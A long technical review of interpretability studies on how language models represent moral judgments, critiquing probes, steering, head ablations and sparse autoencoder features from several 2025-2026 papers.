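A stricter comparison is between moral wrongs and breaches of convention, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished. Hitting someone seems wrong whatever the local rules are, while wearing pajamas to the office is wrong only because of a convention.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, applied this distinction to 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They studied every moral foundation except liberty. They started from published vignettes, had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, and had experts review the results, which gave 216 to 242 sentences per category. Their care direction is the mean last-token activation for the care sentences minus the mean for the social-norm sentences. For some analyses, they subtracted the other foundations instead of social norms.

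These are not minimal pairs, because a care sentence and a social-norm sentence describe unrelated events, and only averaging removes their details. Yu and colleagues checked two surface features, including sentiment. A program that rates sentiment from a text's words found no consistent difference between moral and social-norm sentences. Loyalty averaged +0.21, authority −0.19 and social norms +0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is evidence against a single direction for unpleasantness, although such a program can miss a nasty act described in plain words.

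Sentence length is less well balanced. The social-norm sentences average 11.9 words, fewer than in any moral category, and the loyalty sentences average 14.7. That gap is about 1.7 standard deviations, so a "loyalty" direction could partly represent sentence length.

To test the directions on ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues scored Reddit posts that people had labeled with a moral foundation. At the best layer, the labeled posts scored modestly higher than comparison posts in all seven base models and for all five foundations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation, a random labeled post outscored a random comparison post 66 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. The median across base models was 61 per cent for authority and 56 per cent for loyalty.

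Even these figures somewhat overstate the separation, because Yu and colleagues chose each layer by the size of the separation, from those where the difference had the right sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the sign was wrong at a third of the layers. They also call the comparison posts social-norm posts in one place and non-moral posts in another. Only posts about social norms would test whether the directions separate morality from convention.

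Another of their analyses suggests that the directions contain a good deal of subject matter. They found the sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with each direction and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activate those features, and people checked the descriptions. Some features fit well, such as one for graphic accounts of suffering under care. Others are about topics that merely go with a foundation, like company organization charts under authority or low-calorie food under care. Sentences about authority usually mention a boss or an official and sentences about table manners usually don't, so the subtraction picks up that difference as well. Adding the directions during a run shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as intended in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, but directions that mix moral content with topic could have the same effect.

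The relations among the foundations also vary between studies. Moral Foundations Theory groups care with fairness because both protect individuals, and loyalty with authority and sanctity because all three bind groups together. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson found this grouping, though Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have reached significance because it had only ten ways to split six foundations. Yu and colleagues found loyalty and authority close together in every model, and Reblitz-Richardson found the same at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B. The studies differ on sanctity, which clustered with care at 10 of OLMo-2 1B's 16 layers but stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models Yu and colleagues studied.

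### Reading the standard from the model

Liga and colleagues' normative pairs contain much more of *b*, because they match the moral pairs in form and contrast better conduct with worse. If a model's activations still separate the moral pairs from these, neither the form of the pairs nor the presence of a judgment can explain the difference.

In one test, Liga and colleagues ended each phrase with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of fixed words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety", "manners", "beauty" and "evidence". They put five example sentences first to show the model the vocabulary. Depending on which of the 14 models was tested, the most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The models classified moral phrases as moral 88 per cent of the time. Most mistakes were between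 similar standards, such as etiquette and aesthetics.

Without the examples, accuracy fell to between 54 and 76 per cent. Even with them, the category words together received only 8 to 13 per cent of the probability. The test therefore shows how a model ranks the standards when limited to those words, but not what it would output unprompted.

The standard is also detectable when the prompt doesn't ask for it. For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation is leading towards by approximating the remaining layers with a linear function. They applied it to prompts that end in "is" and call for a word like "good" or "bad". At the best layer, the estimated probability of the moral words was higher for a random moral phrase than for a random normative one 95 to 99 per cent of the time. In the Llama and Qwen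 models, the lens gave the right standard for 77 to 89 per cent of the pairs at the best layer, compared with only 31 to 67 per cent for the model's output. The standard is apparently clearest before the last layers, where the model starts to produce a verdict.

Differences in vocabulary could still explain all of these results. Moral phrases mention theft and crying children, while prudential ones mention tents and safety checks, so a classifier could sort many of them by topic. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that their main pairs don't separate the standard from the topic and wording.

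### Twins and contrast words without valence

Liga and colleagues wrote 35 "twins". Each twin consists of two better-worse pairs, one moral and one non-moral, with the same scenario, verb and edit. In 30 of them, the non-moral pair is prudential, meaning that the consequences fall on the agent alone, while in the moral pair they fall on other people. For example, the moral pair in one twin involves driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the prudential pair involves your own seatbelt. In the other five, the moral pair involves telling someone something, and the non-moral pair involves drawing a conclusion for oneself, which is a matter of evidence. Three language models checked the twins in place of the human annotators, and both pairs passed in 23 of the 35.

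When asked what each phrase was a matter of, the typical model gave the moral words more probability for the moral member than for the other member in 84 per cent of all 35 twins, and in 80 per cent of the 23 that passed. Liga and colleagues had trained a classifier to tell moral from normative pairs in the main set, and they also applied it to the twins without retraining. It gave the moral member the higher score in 90 per cent of the twins when the prompt contained "morally" and in 91 per cent when it didn't. These percentages appear to cover all 35 twins, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

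This is the best evidence so far that the activations carry something closer to the moral standard than to the topic. It also fits how the annotators used the word "moral". Their instructions distinguished moral matters from prudential ones by whose interest is at stake, which is what changes within most of the twins.

If other people, especially vulnerable ones, come up more often in the moral pairs of the main set, the classifier could still have learned just to detect mentions of them. "Your child's seatbelt", for example, mentions a child, unlike "your own seatbelt". Twins that mention the child in both members would help to exclude this simpler explanation, such as "Driving your child to school without fastening her seatbelt" and "Driving your child to school without fastening your own seatbelt".

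The models' verdicts distinguish moral pairs from their non-moral twins less reliably than their activations do. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt (14 models, two prompts each), the preference for the better version was stronger in the moral pair than in its twin, and it was never weaker. Many models can therefore represent a matter as moral without giving a more severe verdict on it.

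In a separate set of 73 pairs, 37 moral and 36 normative, the two versions differ only in a word that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as "with" and "without", "before" and "after", or a number. For example, a moral pair could be "Reading a friend's diary with permission" and "Reading a friend's diary without permission". If a component responds differently to the two versions, the difference can't be due to the valence of "with" or "without".

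Liga and colleagues used these pairs to check a small group of neurons whose removal had weakened moral verdicts more than other verdicts. The difference remained in two of the 14 models after they controlled for the size of each pair's preference, so the valence of the edited word doesn't explain all of the effect. But these pairs don't control for the valence the edited word takes on in context. For example, "without permission" is an unpleasant phrase even though neither word is unpleasant by itself.

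### Varying two things at once

A crossed design includes every combination of two features, so neither can serve as a proxy for the other. The earlier sentences, in which kind and cruel people are each shown as happy and as unhappy, are a small example.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, independently varied whether a moral question was framed around a rule or the consequences of an act, and whether its verdict was permissive or prohibitive. Shi found one direction that tracks the framing and another that tracks the verdict. Each direction's correlation with the other feature was below 0.04 in absolute value. The result held in three instruction-tuned models from different developers.

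Rules are often prohibitions, so without crossing, most of the rule-framed questions might have been prohibitive, and a direction for "rule-based" would also have been a direction for "forbidden". The steering results were consistent with the two being separate. On questions where the two framings call for opposite answers, adding the framing direction corrected errors on the rule-framed versions and left the answers to the consequence-framed ones unchanged, a pattern that a general push towards approval would not produce.

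But crossing can't separate a framing from the words that express it. On newly phrased questions, the framing direction did only modestly better than methods that use the words alone, and Shi claims only a sensitivity to the style of moral reasoning.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, crossed the content of a statement with agreement. They built on Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe without labels. The method makes two copies of each statement, one followed by "Yes" and one by "No", and looks for a direction that gives them opposite scores. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the two scores, each between 0 and 1, training minimizes the average of

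(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that gives everything 0.5.

Sadiekh and colleagues added a second feature by matching each safe statement with a harmful one. One set has 622 pairs, some of which restate the idea ("Women are effective leaders in many fields" against a claim that they are too emotional to lead) while others negate it. Another has 625 pairs that differ by the word "not". It occurs in 53 per cent of the harmful statements and 48 per cent of the safe ones, so detecting it gives a probe almost no help in telling them apart.

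If *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ are the scores for the harmful statement, their contradiction index is

*p*⁺*q*⁺ + *p*⁻*q*⁻

The index is high when the probe's scores amount to accepting both statements or rejecting both. If *p*⁺ = 0.92 and *q*⁺ = 0.14, and each "No" score is 1 minus the matching "Yes" score, the index is about 0.20. A probe that scores everything 0.5 has an index of 0.50.

Across 16 models, those with 2 billion parameters or more were much better at telling safe from harmful statements. Accuracy reached 0.75 in 28 per cent of their layers, compared with 1.6 per cent of layers in the smaller models. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while the two ways of writing pairs differed by only 0.07. The probes were therefore responding to the meaning of "not" and not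 just to the presence of a token in that position.

The separation was still weak. Among the layers of larger models that reached an accuracy of 0.75, the median contradiction index was 0.41, which corresponds to scores of roughly 0.71 and 0.29. A bigger problem is that the safe statements are mostly true and the harmful ones mostly false, and Contrast-Consistent Search was designed to find truth. The "ttt" control can't distinguish truth from harm, because removing "not" affects both equally. Distinguishing them would require harmless pairs that differ in truth, such as "Cats are mammals" / "Cats are not mammals". If the same direction separated those pairs, the result would be about truth.

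### Whether the two kinds of pair measure different things

Reblitz-Richardson's moral-neutral pairs give directions that share a component not found in the directions for unrelated concepts. Liga and colleagues used better-worse pairs, and the resulting directions are hardly specific to morality. They subtracted the average activation of the worse versions from that of the better ones, three quarters of the way through each model. The directions from moral and normative pairs had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 with each other, and even descriptive pairs, which don't concern anyone's conduct, gave a similar direction.

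Both results can be right, because moral subject matter cancels in a better-worse pair but not in a moral-neutral one. Let *c* be the trace of moral subject matter and *v* the trace of a favorable verdict by any standard. Let *i* be whatever a favorable moral verdict has that other favorable verdicts lack. Leaving aside the unwanted differences, the activations are:

| | Better version | Worse version |
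|---|---|---|
| Moral pair | *c* + *v* + *i* | *c* − *v* − *i* |
| Normative pair | *v* | −*v* |

Subtracting neutral sentences from moral ones leaves *c*, as long as good and bad deeds balance. Subtracting the worse sentence from the better one within a moral pair leaves 2*v* + 2*i*. The first difference can therefore be specific to morality even if the second is mostly a good-or-bad verdict shared with other norms.

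Liga and colleagues measured both directions in the same models. Their content direction, which corresponds to *c*, is the average over the moral phrases minus the average over the normative ones. Its cosine with the verdict direction ranged from −0.01 to −0.47, so the two are clearly different, though not always unrelated. The negative values mean that moral content leans unfavorable. Adding the content direction made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral, but without a cue word it also lowered their evaluations of every kind of pair.

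A specifically moral judgment would appear only in *i*. A researcher could isolate it by subtracting the better-worse difference for normative pairs from the one for moral pairs, which leaves 2*i*. The cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 set a rough limit on the size of *i*. If *i* is at right angles to *v* and the estimates are exact, it is between 0.36 and 0.96 times as long as *v*.

That would be substantial, but the estimates are noisy because each direction is an average over a limited number of pairs and still contains traces of their particular words. In the worked example with 40 word pairs, directions from two random halves of the same set had a cosine of only 0.67. Noise could therefore account for the whole shortfall from 1, and *i* might be zero. Comparing two halves of the moral pairs in the same models would show how much of the shortfall is noise.

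Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that the six models they studied don't reduce ethics to a single good-bad dimension. They trained probes on the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark (deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality) in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, then tested each probe on the other parts. Probes trained on deontology worked fairly well on virtue, but in Llama-3.3-70B those trained on commonsense morality were close to chance on justice.

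That conclusion is compatible with a shared verdict direction. A probe uses whatever best separates its training examples. If the format of one part of the benchmark offers an easier cue than the verdict, the probe will fail on the other parts, even if all five share a verdict direction. Xu and colleagues found in later checks that their probes depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. The pairs of Liga and colleagues keep the form constant across standards, so they are the better test of whether the verdict is shared.

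What *c* represents is less certain. It could include emotional salience or anything else that comes with judging conduct if it is measured against neutral sentences. It is closer to the moral standard when measured against other norms, as in the twins, though mentioning another person may still contribute. Reblitz-Richardson used OLMo models while Liga and colleagues used Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so their directions can't be compared directly. Running both sets of pairs through one model would show whether the part common to the six foundations points the same way as the difference between moral and other norms.

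## Intervention experiments: which parts of the model the pairs pick out

In Shalev Merin's word problems, a probe could easily detect the number of red park benches at the end of the prompt, yet changing that number almost never altered the answer. Probes for moral content could also detect information that the model doesn't use. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its answer changes.

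A probe can mislead by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that in any finite sample, even a direction that a network ignores will correlate slightly with the label, so a probe may give it weight. This is a real danger for Reblitz-Richardson's probes for the moral foundations, which were trained on few sentences.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe picks out with those that affect the model's answers. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions falsely, and took a probe that detects truth in its activations. They then ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features by how closely they line up with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to small changes in them. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common. Removing 16 features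 that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, while removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 1 per cent. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller (12 against 8.5 per cent).

How well a probe can read a feature from activations doesn't establish whether the model uses that feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in a vision model that counts objects. The middle-layer activations for the objects affect the model's count, even though a probe can barely read the count from them. In the last layers, a probe reads the count easily, but changing the activations has little effect on the output.

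### A moral distinction that one model encodes without using

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) applies this test to moral judgment. The researchers took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each, 400 to 900 characters long. They gave these to two versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B: the pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned model, which was trained further to follow requests. Each model had to judge whether the actions were justified, and the researchers compared its logits for "Yes" and "No", the raw scores from which it computes each word's probability.

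| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, sympathetic against condemning, at the best layer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas that shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between the framing and the Yes/No direction, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe can distinguish the two tellings in both models, but the verdict changes only in the instruction-tuned model. The framing direction is the average activation for the sympathetic versions minus the average for the condemning ones, and the Yes/No direction is the one along which the output moves from "No" to "Yes". The last row shows that these directions overlap in the instruction-tuned model but are almost at right angles in the pretrained model, which suggests why changing the framing hardly affects the pretrained model's answer.

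Interventions in the instruction-tuned model support this account. Copying the last token's activation at layer 20 from the condemning run into the sympathetic one recovered 89 per cent of the difference in verdict, and copying in the other direction recovered 52 per cent. The researchers also picked the ten attention heads that write most strongly towards "Yes" for sympathetic versions and replaced their outputs with averages. This reduced the shift by 59 per cent, from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference. They picked and tested the heads on the same dilemmas, so the 59 per cent may be somewhat too high.

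The versions are far from minimal pairs. In one dilemma, the man who is about to kill most of humanity narrates the sympathetic version, and a refugee boy he kills narrates the condemning one. A probe could succeed by detecting who is speaking or how much suffering the text mentions. The probe's accuracy was at least 0.85 even in the earliest layers, which suggests that vocabulary explains much of that accuracy. However, the shift in verdict remained in ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary (+10.78).

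The zero for the pretrained model has another possible explanation. A model that has only learned to continue text may not treat the prompt as a question to answer with "Yes" or "No", and then no feature of the dilemma would change the probabilities of those two words. The result shows that the pretrained model doesn't use the distinction for a "Yes" or "No" answer, but it might still use it when the verdict is the next word of an ordinary sentence.

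### Steering along the difference within a pair

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with true minimal pairs, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" / "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they subtracted one version's activation from the other's at the last token. They did this in ten layers, using the output of the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that contains the neurons. They then ran one version and added to each block's output

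α · *s* · σ · *v* / √10

where *v* is the difference scaled to length 1, σ is the spread of the numbers in that output, *s* is +1 or −1, and α is the strength. They measured the change in the logit margin, which is the logit for approving words like "acceptable" minus the logit for disapproving ones like "wrong".

To decide which changes were large enough to count, they steered neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is" at strengths up to 1. They set the threshold at 0.078, the change that only 5 per cent of those trials exceeded. At the best strength, 1.2, the margin moved past the threshold in the expected direction for 57 of the 284 moral pairs, or 20.1 per cent. In a second experiment, they changed only those neurons in two late layers whose activations differed most between the two versions. With one neuron per layer, 89.1 per cent of the pairs "flipped", and with five, all of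 them did, while pushing in the opposite direction reversed the effect.

It would be remarkable if ten neurons controlled a model's moral verdicts. Several features of the design make the result much weaker than that.

The 284 pairs are not independent, because Liga and Yu expanded a smaller set of seed contrasts with fixed changes, such as replacing "morally" with "ethically" or adding "In general," at the start. A seed that works may therefore count several times, and the traces of its particular verbs repeat each time.

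A flip appears to mean that the margin moved by more than the neuron threshold of 0.039, which was half the other threshold. It also can't mean that the verdict changed from "wrong" to "acceptable" in every pair, because the model already leaned towards approval in 253 of the 284 before any steering. A shift of 0.039 multiplies the odds of one word over another by *e*^0.039, or 1.04, which would raise a 60 per cent chance of "acceptable" against "wrong" to 61 per cent. The median shift in *Decoded but Unused* was 6.83, which multiplies the odds by more than 900.

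The direction of the effect doesn't provide much evidence either. Liga and Yu set the sign *s* by trying a small push in each layer and reversing it if the margin moved the wrong way, and they did the same for each neuron. With this procedure, almost any direction that affects the margin will push it towards approval, and a small push the opposite way will usually move it away from approval. The important test is whether the pair's own difference works better than a random direction, and they left that comparison for later work. Liga and colleagues later ran a similar comparison in Llama-3.2-1B. Steering along a moral direction moved the score over a range of 0.48, against an average of 0.12 for 20 random directions, but the best random direction reached 0.35.

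The result also depends on the steering strength. Liga and Yu chose 1.2 because it worked best on the pairs they report, which they acknowledge can inflate the result. They had also set the threshold using strengths only up to 1. At strength 1, ten moral pairs (3.5 per cent) passed. They had set the threshold so that 5 per cent of trials on neutral sentences, about capitals and the weather, would exceed it, counting changes in both directions. Within the calibrated range, then, steering affected the moral pairs hardly more than the neutral sentences.

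The size of the push may also explain why changing a few neurons worked better than changing whole layers. According to the published formulas, the whole-layer push has length 1.2σ/√10, or about 0.4σ, in each layer. Moving five neurons by 1.2σ each gives a push of length 1.2√5σ, or about 2.7σ, which is about seven times as long. The comparison is rough because the two experiments apparently intervene at different points of the block, where σ may differ. But a longer push and a lower threshold would produce more "flips" even if the neurons had no special role.

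Liga and Yu report perfect specificity because steering didn't change the text the model wrote after a neutral prompt in any of 852 comparisons. But it's unclear whether the steering was on. They describe using a mask in these runs that allows steering only if it marks the last token as active, and they don't say whether it did. The threshold of 0.078 implies that steering had some effect on neutral prompts during calibration, but the test of the written text may have used another setting. Even with the steering on, the test was easy to pass. A change of 0.078 in a logit would almost never replace "Paris" as the most likely word after "The capital of France is", and it would seldom change the most likely word after a moral prompt either.

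The experiment therefore shows that small interventions in the feed-forward blocks can slightly change a moral verdict, but not that the neurons represent moral concepts or that the pairs picked out the right neurons.

### How the effect of a pair divides among attention heads

In their follow-up, Liga and colleagues replaced the neutral prompts with much closer controls. An earlier search using 73 moral pairs had found, in each of 14 models, ten attention heads with much larger effects on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. They then tested these "located heads" on the 227 new pairs that the annotators had approved. If the heads respond specifically to moral content, their effects should be larger for comforting or mocking a child than for inspecting or forgetting a tent.

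They patched one head at a time, from the better version of a pair into the worse one. The effect *e*ᵢₕ of head *h* on pair *i* is the resulting change in the score, which again compares the probabilities of approving and disapproving words. Some pairs move every head more than others do, so they converted each effect into a share:

shareᵢₕ = |*e*ᵢₕ| / (|*e*ᵢ₁| + |*e*ᵢ₂| + … + |*e*ᵢₖ|)

where *k* is the number of heads in the model. The shares for each pair add up to 1.

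Here is an invented example with four heads, of which A and B are the located ones:

| Pair | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D | Sum of sizes | Share of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Normative, if the heads serve both kinds | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Normative, if the heads are mainly moral | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

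In the second row, every effect is half as large as in the first, but A and B still account for 80 per cent of the total, so the ratio of the moral share to the normative share is 1. In the third row the ratio is 2, because other heads account for a larger share of the total effect on the normative pair. The share ignores the sign of each effect, so a head that shifts the verdict in the wrong direction counts as much as one that shifts it in the right direction.

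Across the 14 models, the real ratio was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally", with a 97.5 per cent confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. When the prompt ended in just "is", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the located heads had a slightly smaller share on moral pairs. Liga and colleagues decided in advance to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful preference, and both intervals fall within that range. The absence of a moral preference is more convincing because the search favored heads with large effects on moral pairs.

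The result is more certain for the models as a group than for any single model. Single-model ratios ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 with "morally" and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it, and many of their intervals extend beyond the range. No model came close to 1.5, the ratio that would have counted as a strong moral preference.

The located heads are not specific to conduct either. Their share was about a sixth smaller on descriptive pairs about things, such as a harvest after good or bad weather, than on normative pairs. Liga and colleagues also wrote descriptive pairs about people, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" / "Losing the raffle at the village fair", which differ in luck rather than conduct. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these as on normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00). With "morally", the share was about halfway between those for normative pairs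 and pairs about things. Language models checked the pairs about people in place of the annotators, so people might reject a few of them.

A large patching effect means little without a comparison across pair types. Copying the output of the first feed-forward block recovered 70 to 80 per cent of the preference in every model, for moral, normative and descriptive pairs alike. That block mostly carries the identity of the contrast word, but researchers who patched only moral pairs could have mistaken it for the most important moral component in the model.

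### What happens without the heads

Patching shows that a head's output *can* move the verdict, but the model might reach the same verdict without it. To test this, Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of all ten located heads with their averages over many prompts, which removes whatever the heads contribute about a particular phrase. They measured how much of the preference for the better version disappeared, and did the same with 20 random sets of ten heads.

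The table gives the median loss over the 14 models, in per cent. Only the first two prompts start with two example sentences about a sunny day and a flat tire.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Normative pairs | Ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then the phrase and "is morally" | 23 | 28 | 1 |
| Examples, then the phrase and "is" | 18 | 21 | 1 |
| The phrase and "is" | 24 | 22 | 3 |
| A question that asks whether the phrase is good or bad | 30 | 35 | 3 to 4 |
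| A choice between the two versions, labeled A and B | 24 | 21 | 5 to 7 |

The models depend on these heads, but in most of the prompts they depend on them at least as much for prudence, manners, taste and evidence as for morality. On moral pairs in the first two prompts, the located heads mattered more than every random set in 10 of the 14 models. The exceptions include Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, where averaging any ten heads can destroy the preference, so the test is uninformative for those two models.

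All those phrases came from the same researchers, so they also tested the heads on 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. Half describe acceptable acts ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ones ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the located heads reduced the difference in average score between the two halves by 37 to 39 per cent, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads.

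But the models could still tell the scenarios apart. In one of the prompts, a random acceptable scenario outscored a random unacceptable one 90 per cent of the time before the removal and 86 per cent afterwards. Removing the heads weakens the verdicts much more than it makes them wrong. The results show that the heads matter for sentences written by other people, but not whether they matter especially for morality, because all the scenarios are moral.

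The choice between A and B is the hardest test of the claim that these heads carry judgment in general, because neither the prompt nor the answer contains an evaluative word. In this test, removing the located heads weakened the preference more than removing any random set in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on normative ones, and in two models the preference grew. As a control, Liga and colleagues asked which option contained a given word. Removing the heads then caused a drop of only 6 to 7 per cent, about as much as removing random ones. Some models apparently use these heads to choose the better act, while in others the heads may do more to turn a judgment into words like "good" and "wrong".

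### Adding approval and removing morality

Experiments with directions give similar results. Liga and colleagues computed the verdict direction (better versions minus worse ones) on half of the pairs and added it at the last token of the phrases in the other half. In all 14 models it raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases alike, typically by 70 to 150 per cent of the original score gap between the pair's two versions. At 100 per cent, "Mocking a crying child" gets the score that "Comforting a crying child" had before. The comforting version's score also rises, so the direction adds approval to whatever the phrase describes.

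According to the paper's main text, this direction came from normative pairs, but according to the appendix, it was an average over moral and normative pairs. A direction from normative pairs alone would be better evidence of a shared mechanism, because it would not come from any moral judgments. The difference probably matters little in practice, since the directions from the two kinds of pair were so similar.

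Something more specific to morality appeared when they removed a direction instead. They used the Jacobian lens to find the direction that raises moral words such as "morality" relative to words for the other standards. If *u* is this direction scaled to length 1, then removing it from an activation *h* gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

which leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. They also tried reversing the direction, or exchanging it for the one for safety words.

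When the prompt didn't contain "morally", removing or exchanging the direction lowered the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent. The preference on normative pairs fell by about half as much in three of the eight models and didn't fall in the other five. On descriptive pairs, it fell by at most 2 per cent. The drop was specific to moral pairs in seven of the eight models, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Liga and colleagues derived the direction from a handful of words, not from the pairs, so they couldn't have fitted it to the result. When the prompt contained "morally", the drop was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

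A search among neurons gave effects of the same size, but they are harder to interpret as moral. Liga and colleagues chose the 25 neurons per layer that best separated moral from normative pairs in one half of the set, then averaged out their activity on the other half. In four Llama models, this lowered the preference on moral pairs by 5 to 9 per cent and barely changed it on the others. But it had about the same effect on both members of the twins, where the same harm falls either on someone else or on the agent. In Llama-3.2-1B, the preference fell by 5.9 per cent on the moral member and 5.4 per cent on its prudential twin. These neurons seem to respond more to situations that are common in moral pairs, such as driving with an unfastened seatbelt, than to whose interests are at stake.

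### What is left of a "moral circuit"

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, and a moral circuit would be one that the model needs for moral judgments but not for others. The located heads looked like part of a moral circuit only when Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs with descriptive pairs about things, not when they compared them with pairs about manners and tents. The heads also attend to the contrast word and the end of the prompt about as much in moral pairs as in normative pairs, and the preference reaches the last token at about the same layer in both.

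The located heads receive information about which standard applies. A classifier can identify the standard from their output 83 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It does equally well with the output of ten random heads. Here again, the information can be decoded, but the located heads' contribution to the verdict depends on it little, if at all.

The remaining explanation is a general mechanism for evaluation plus a small contribution from the moral standard, which accounts for a few per cent of the preference in small models. I would not rule out a larger moral contribution elsewhere. Removing the ten heads leaves about three quarters of the preference in place, so most of the verdict does not depend on them, and the feed-forward blocks contribute more of it directly to the output than all the attention heads combined. A moral computation spread thinly over many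 components could also run in the same layers as the general one, and the tests on small sets of heads and neurons could miss it.

*Decoded but Unused* agrees with this picture on the output side. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, the framing direction overlaps with good/bad, True/False and every other evaluative word pair tested, but barely overlaps with neutral pairs such as cat/dog. On the input side, the two studies seem to disagree. At layer 25, positive and negative descriptions of food, music and weather produced almost no overlap with the Yes/No direction (a cosine of 0.02, against 0.31 for the moral dilemmas), which suggests a route reserved for moral content. However, cosines don't measure causal effects, and the non-moral descriptions had their own peak of 0.14 at layer 32. Removing the same ten heads while the model judges a meal would test whether the route is separate.

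The studies also differ on what instruction tuning does. Liga and colleagues found clear moral preferences in all seven of their pretrained models, which only had to complete a sentence. The effect was also distributed similarly across the heads before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven model pairs and 0.78 in the other. This supports a more mundane explanation for the zero in the pretrained Gemma, which is that the model may have linked moral content to judgment but not reliably answered questions. The models and texts differ, though, so only a sentence-completion test on the same Gemma model would settle it.

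Liga and colleagues' evidence on the difference between moral and other norms comes entirely from short English phrases on which people agree. Apart from the choice between A and B, they read every verdict from the probabilities of single evaluative words, so the results may not extend to a model that reasons through a case over several paragraphs. The largest models they tested have 14 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models received plain text without the chat format they were trained on, so their results describe how they finish a sentence, which may differ from how they answer a person asking for advice.

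## Audits of templates: what fixed wording adds to the result

The two versions of a pair differ only in the contrast word. When a researcher subtracts one activation from the other, the fixed wording cancels only to the extent that it adds the same thing to both. A fixed word like "morally" at the end of a prompt can also switch on parts of the model that are otherwise inactive. Those parts then seem to represent morality when the researcher compares these pairs with pairs that end differently.

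### The word "morally"

Liga and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for moral sparse autoencoder features, using 14 autoencoders for seven of their models. They measured how much each feature's activation changed between the two versions of a pair, and kept the features that changed more on 73 moral pairs than on 105 neutral ones. Each autoencoder had between 37 and 222 of these. At the same effect size, 4 to 18 times as many features separated moral pairs from neutral pairs as separated moral pairs from normative pairs. Most of the features seemed to respond to conduct being judged by any norm.

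But the moral and normative pairs also had the same ending, "is morally", while most of the neutral pairs ended in "is typically". Liga and colleagues therefore exchanged the endings and measured the average activation of 91 selected features at layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B:

| Content of the prompt | Ends in "typically" or similar | Ends in "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| Moral | 0.007 | 0.150 |

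When a prompt ends with "morally", the features activate almost as strongly for a neutral prompt (0.096) as for a normative one (0.108). A moral prompt with the same ending raises activation to 0.150, about 50% higher than the neutral prompt. Without "morally", activation stays close to zero even for a moral prompt.

The cue word "morally" is in both versions of a moral pair, but its effect didn't cancel, probably because a feature that responds to the word varies a little from prompt to prompt and so differs between the two versions. On a neutral pair, which ends in "typically", the feature is zero both times, so its change is exactly zero. The search will then select the feature whether or not the variation has anything to do with morality. Consistent with this, 63 to 95 per cent of the selected features were never active on any neutral prompt.

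The 227 pairs that the annotators approved gave the same result. In all 14 dictionaries, the selected features were 70 to 99 per cent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones when both ended in "is morally". Even "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them strongly. Without the cue word, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its former level.

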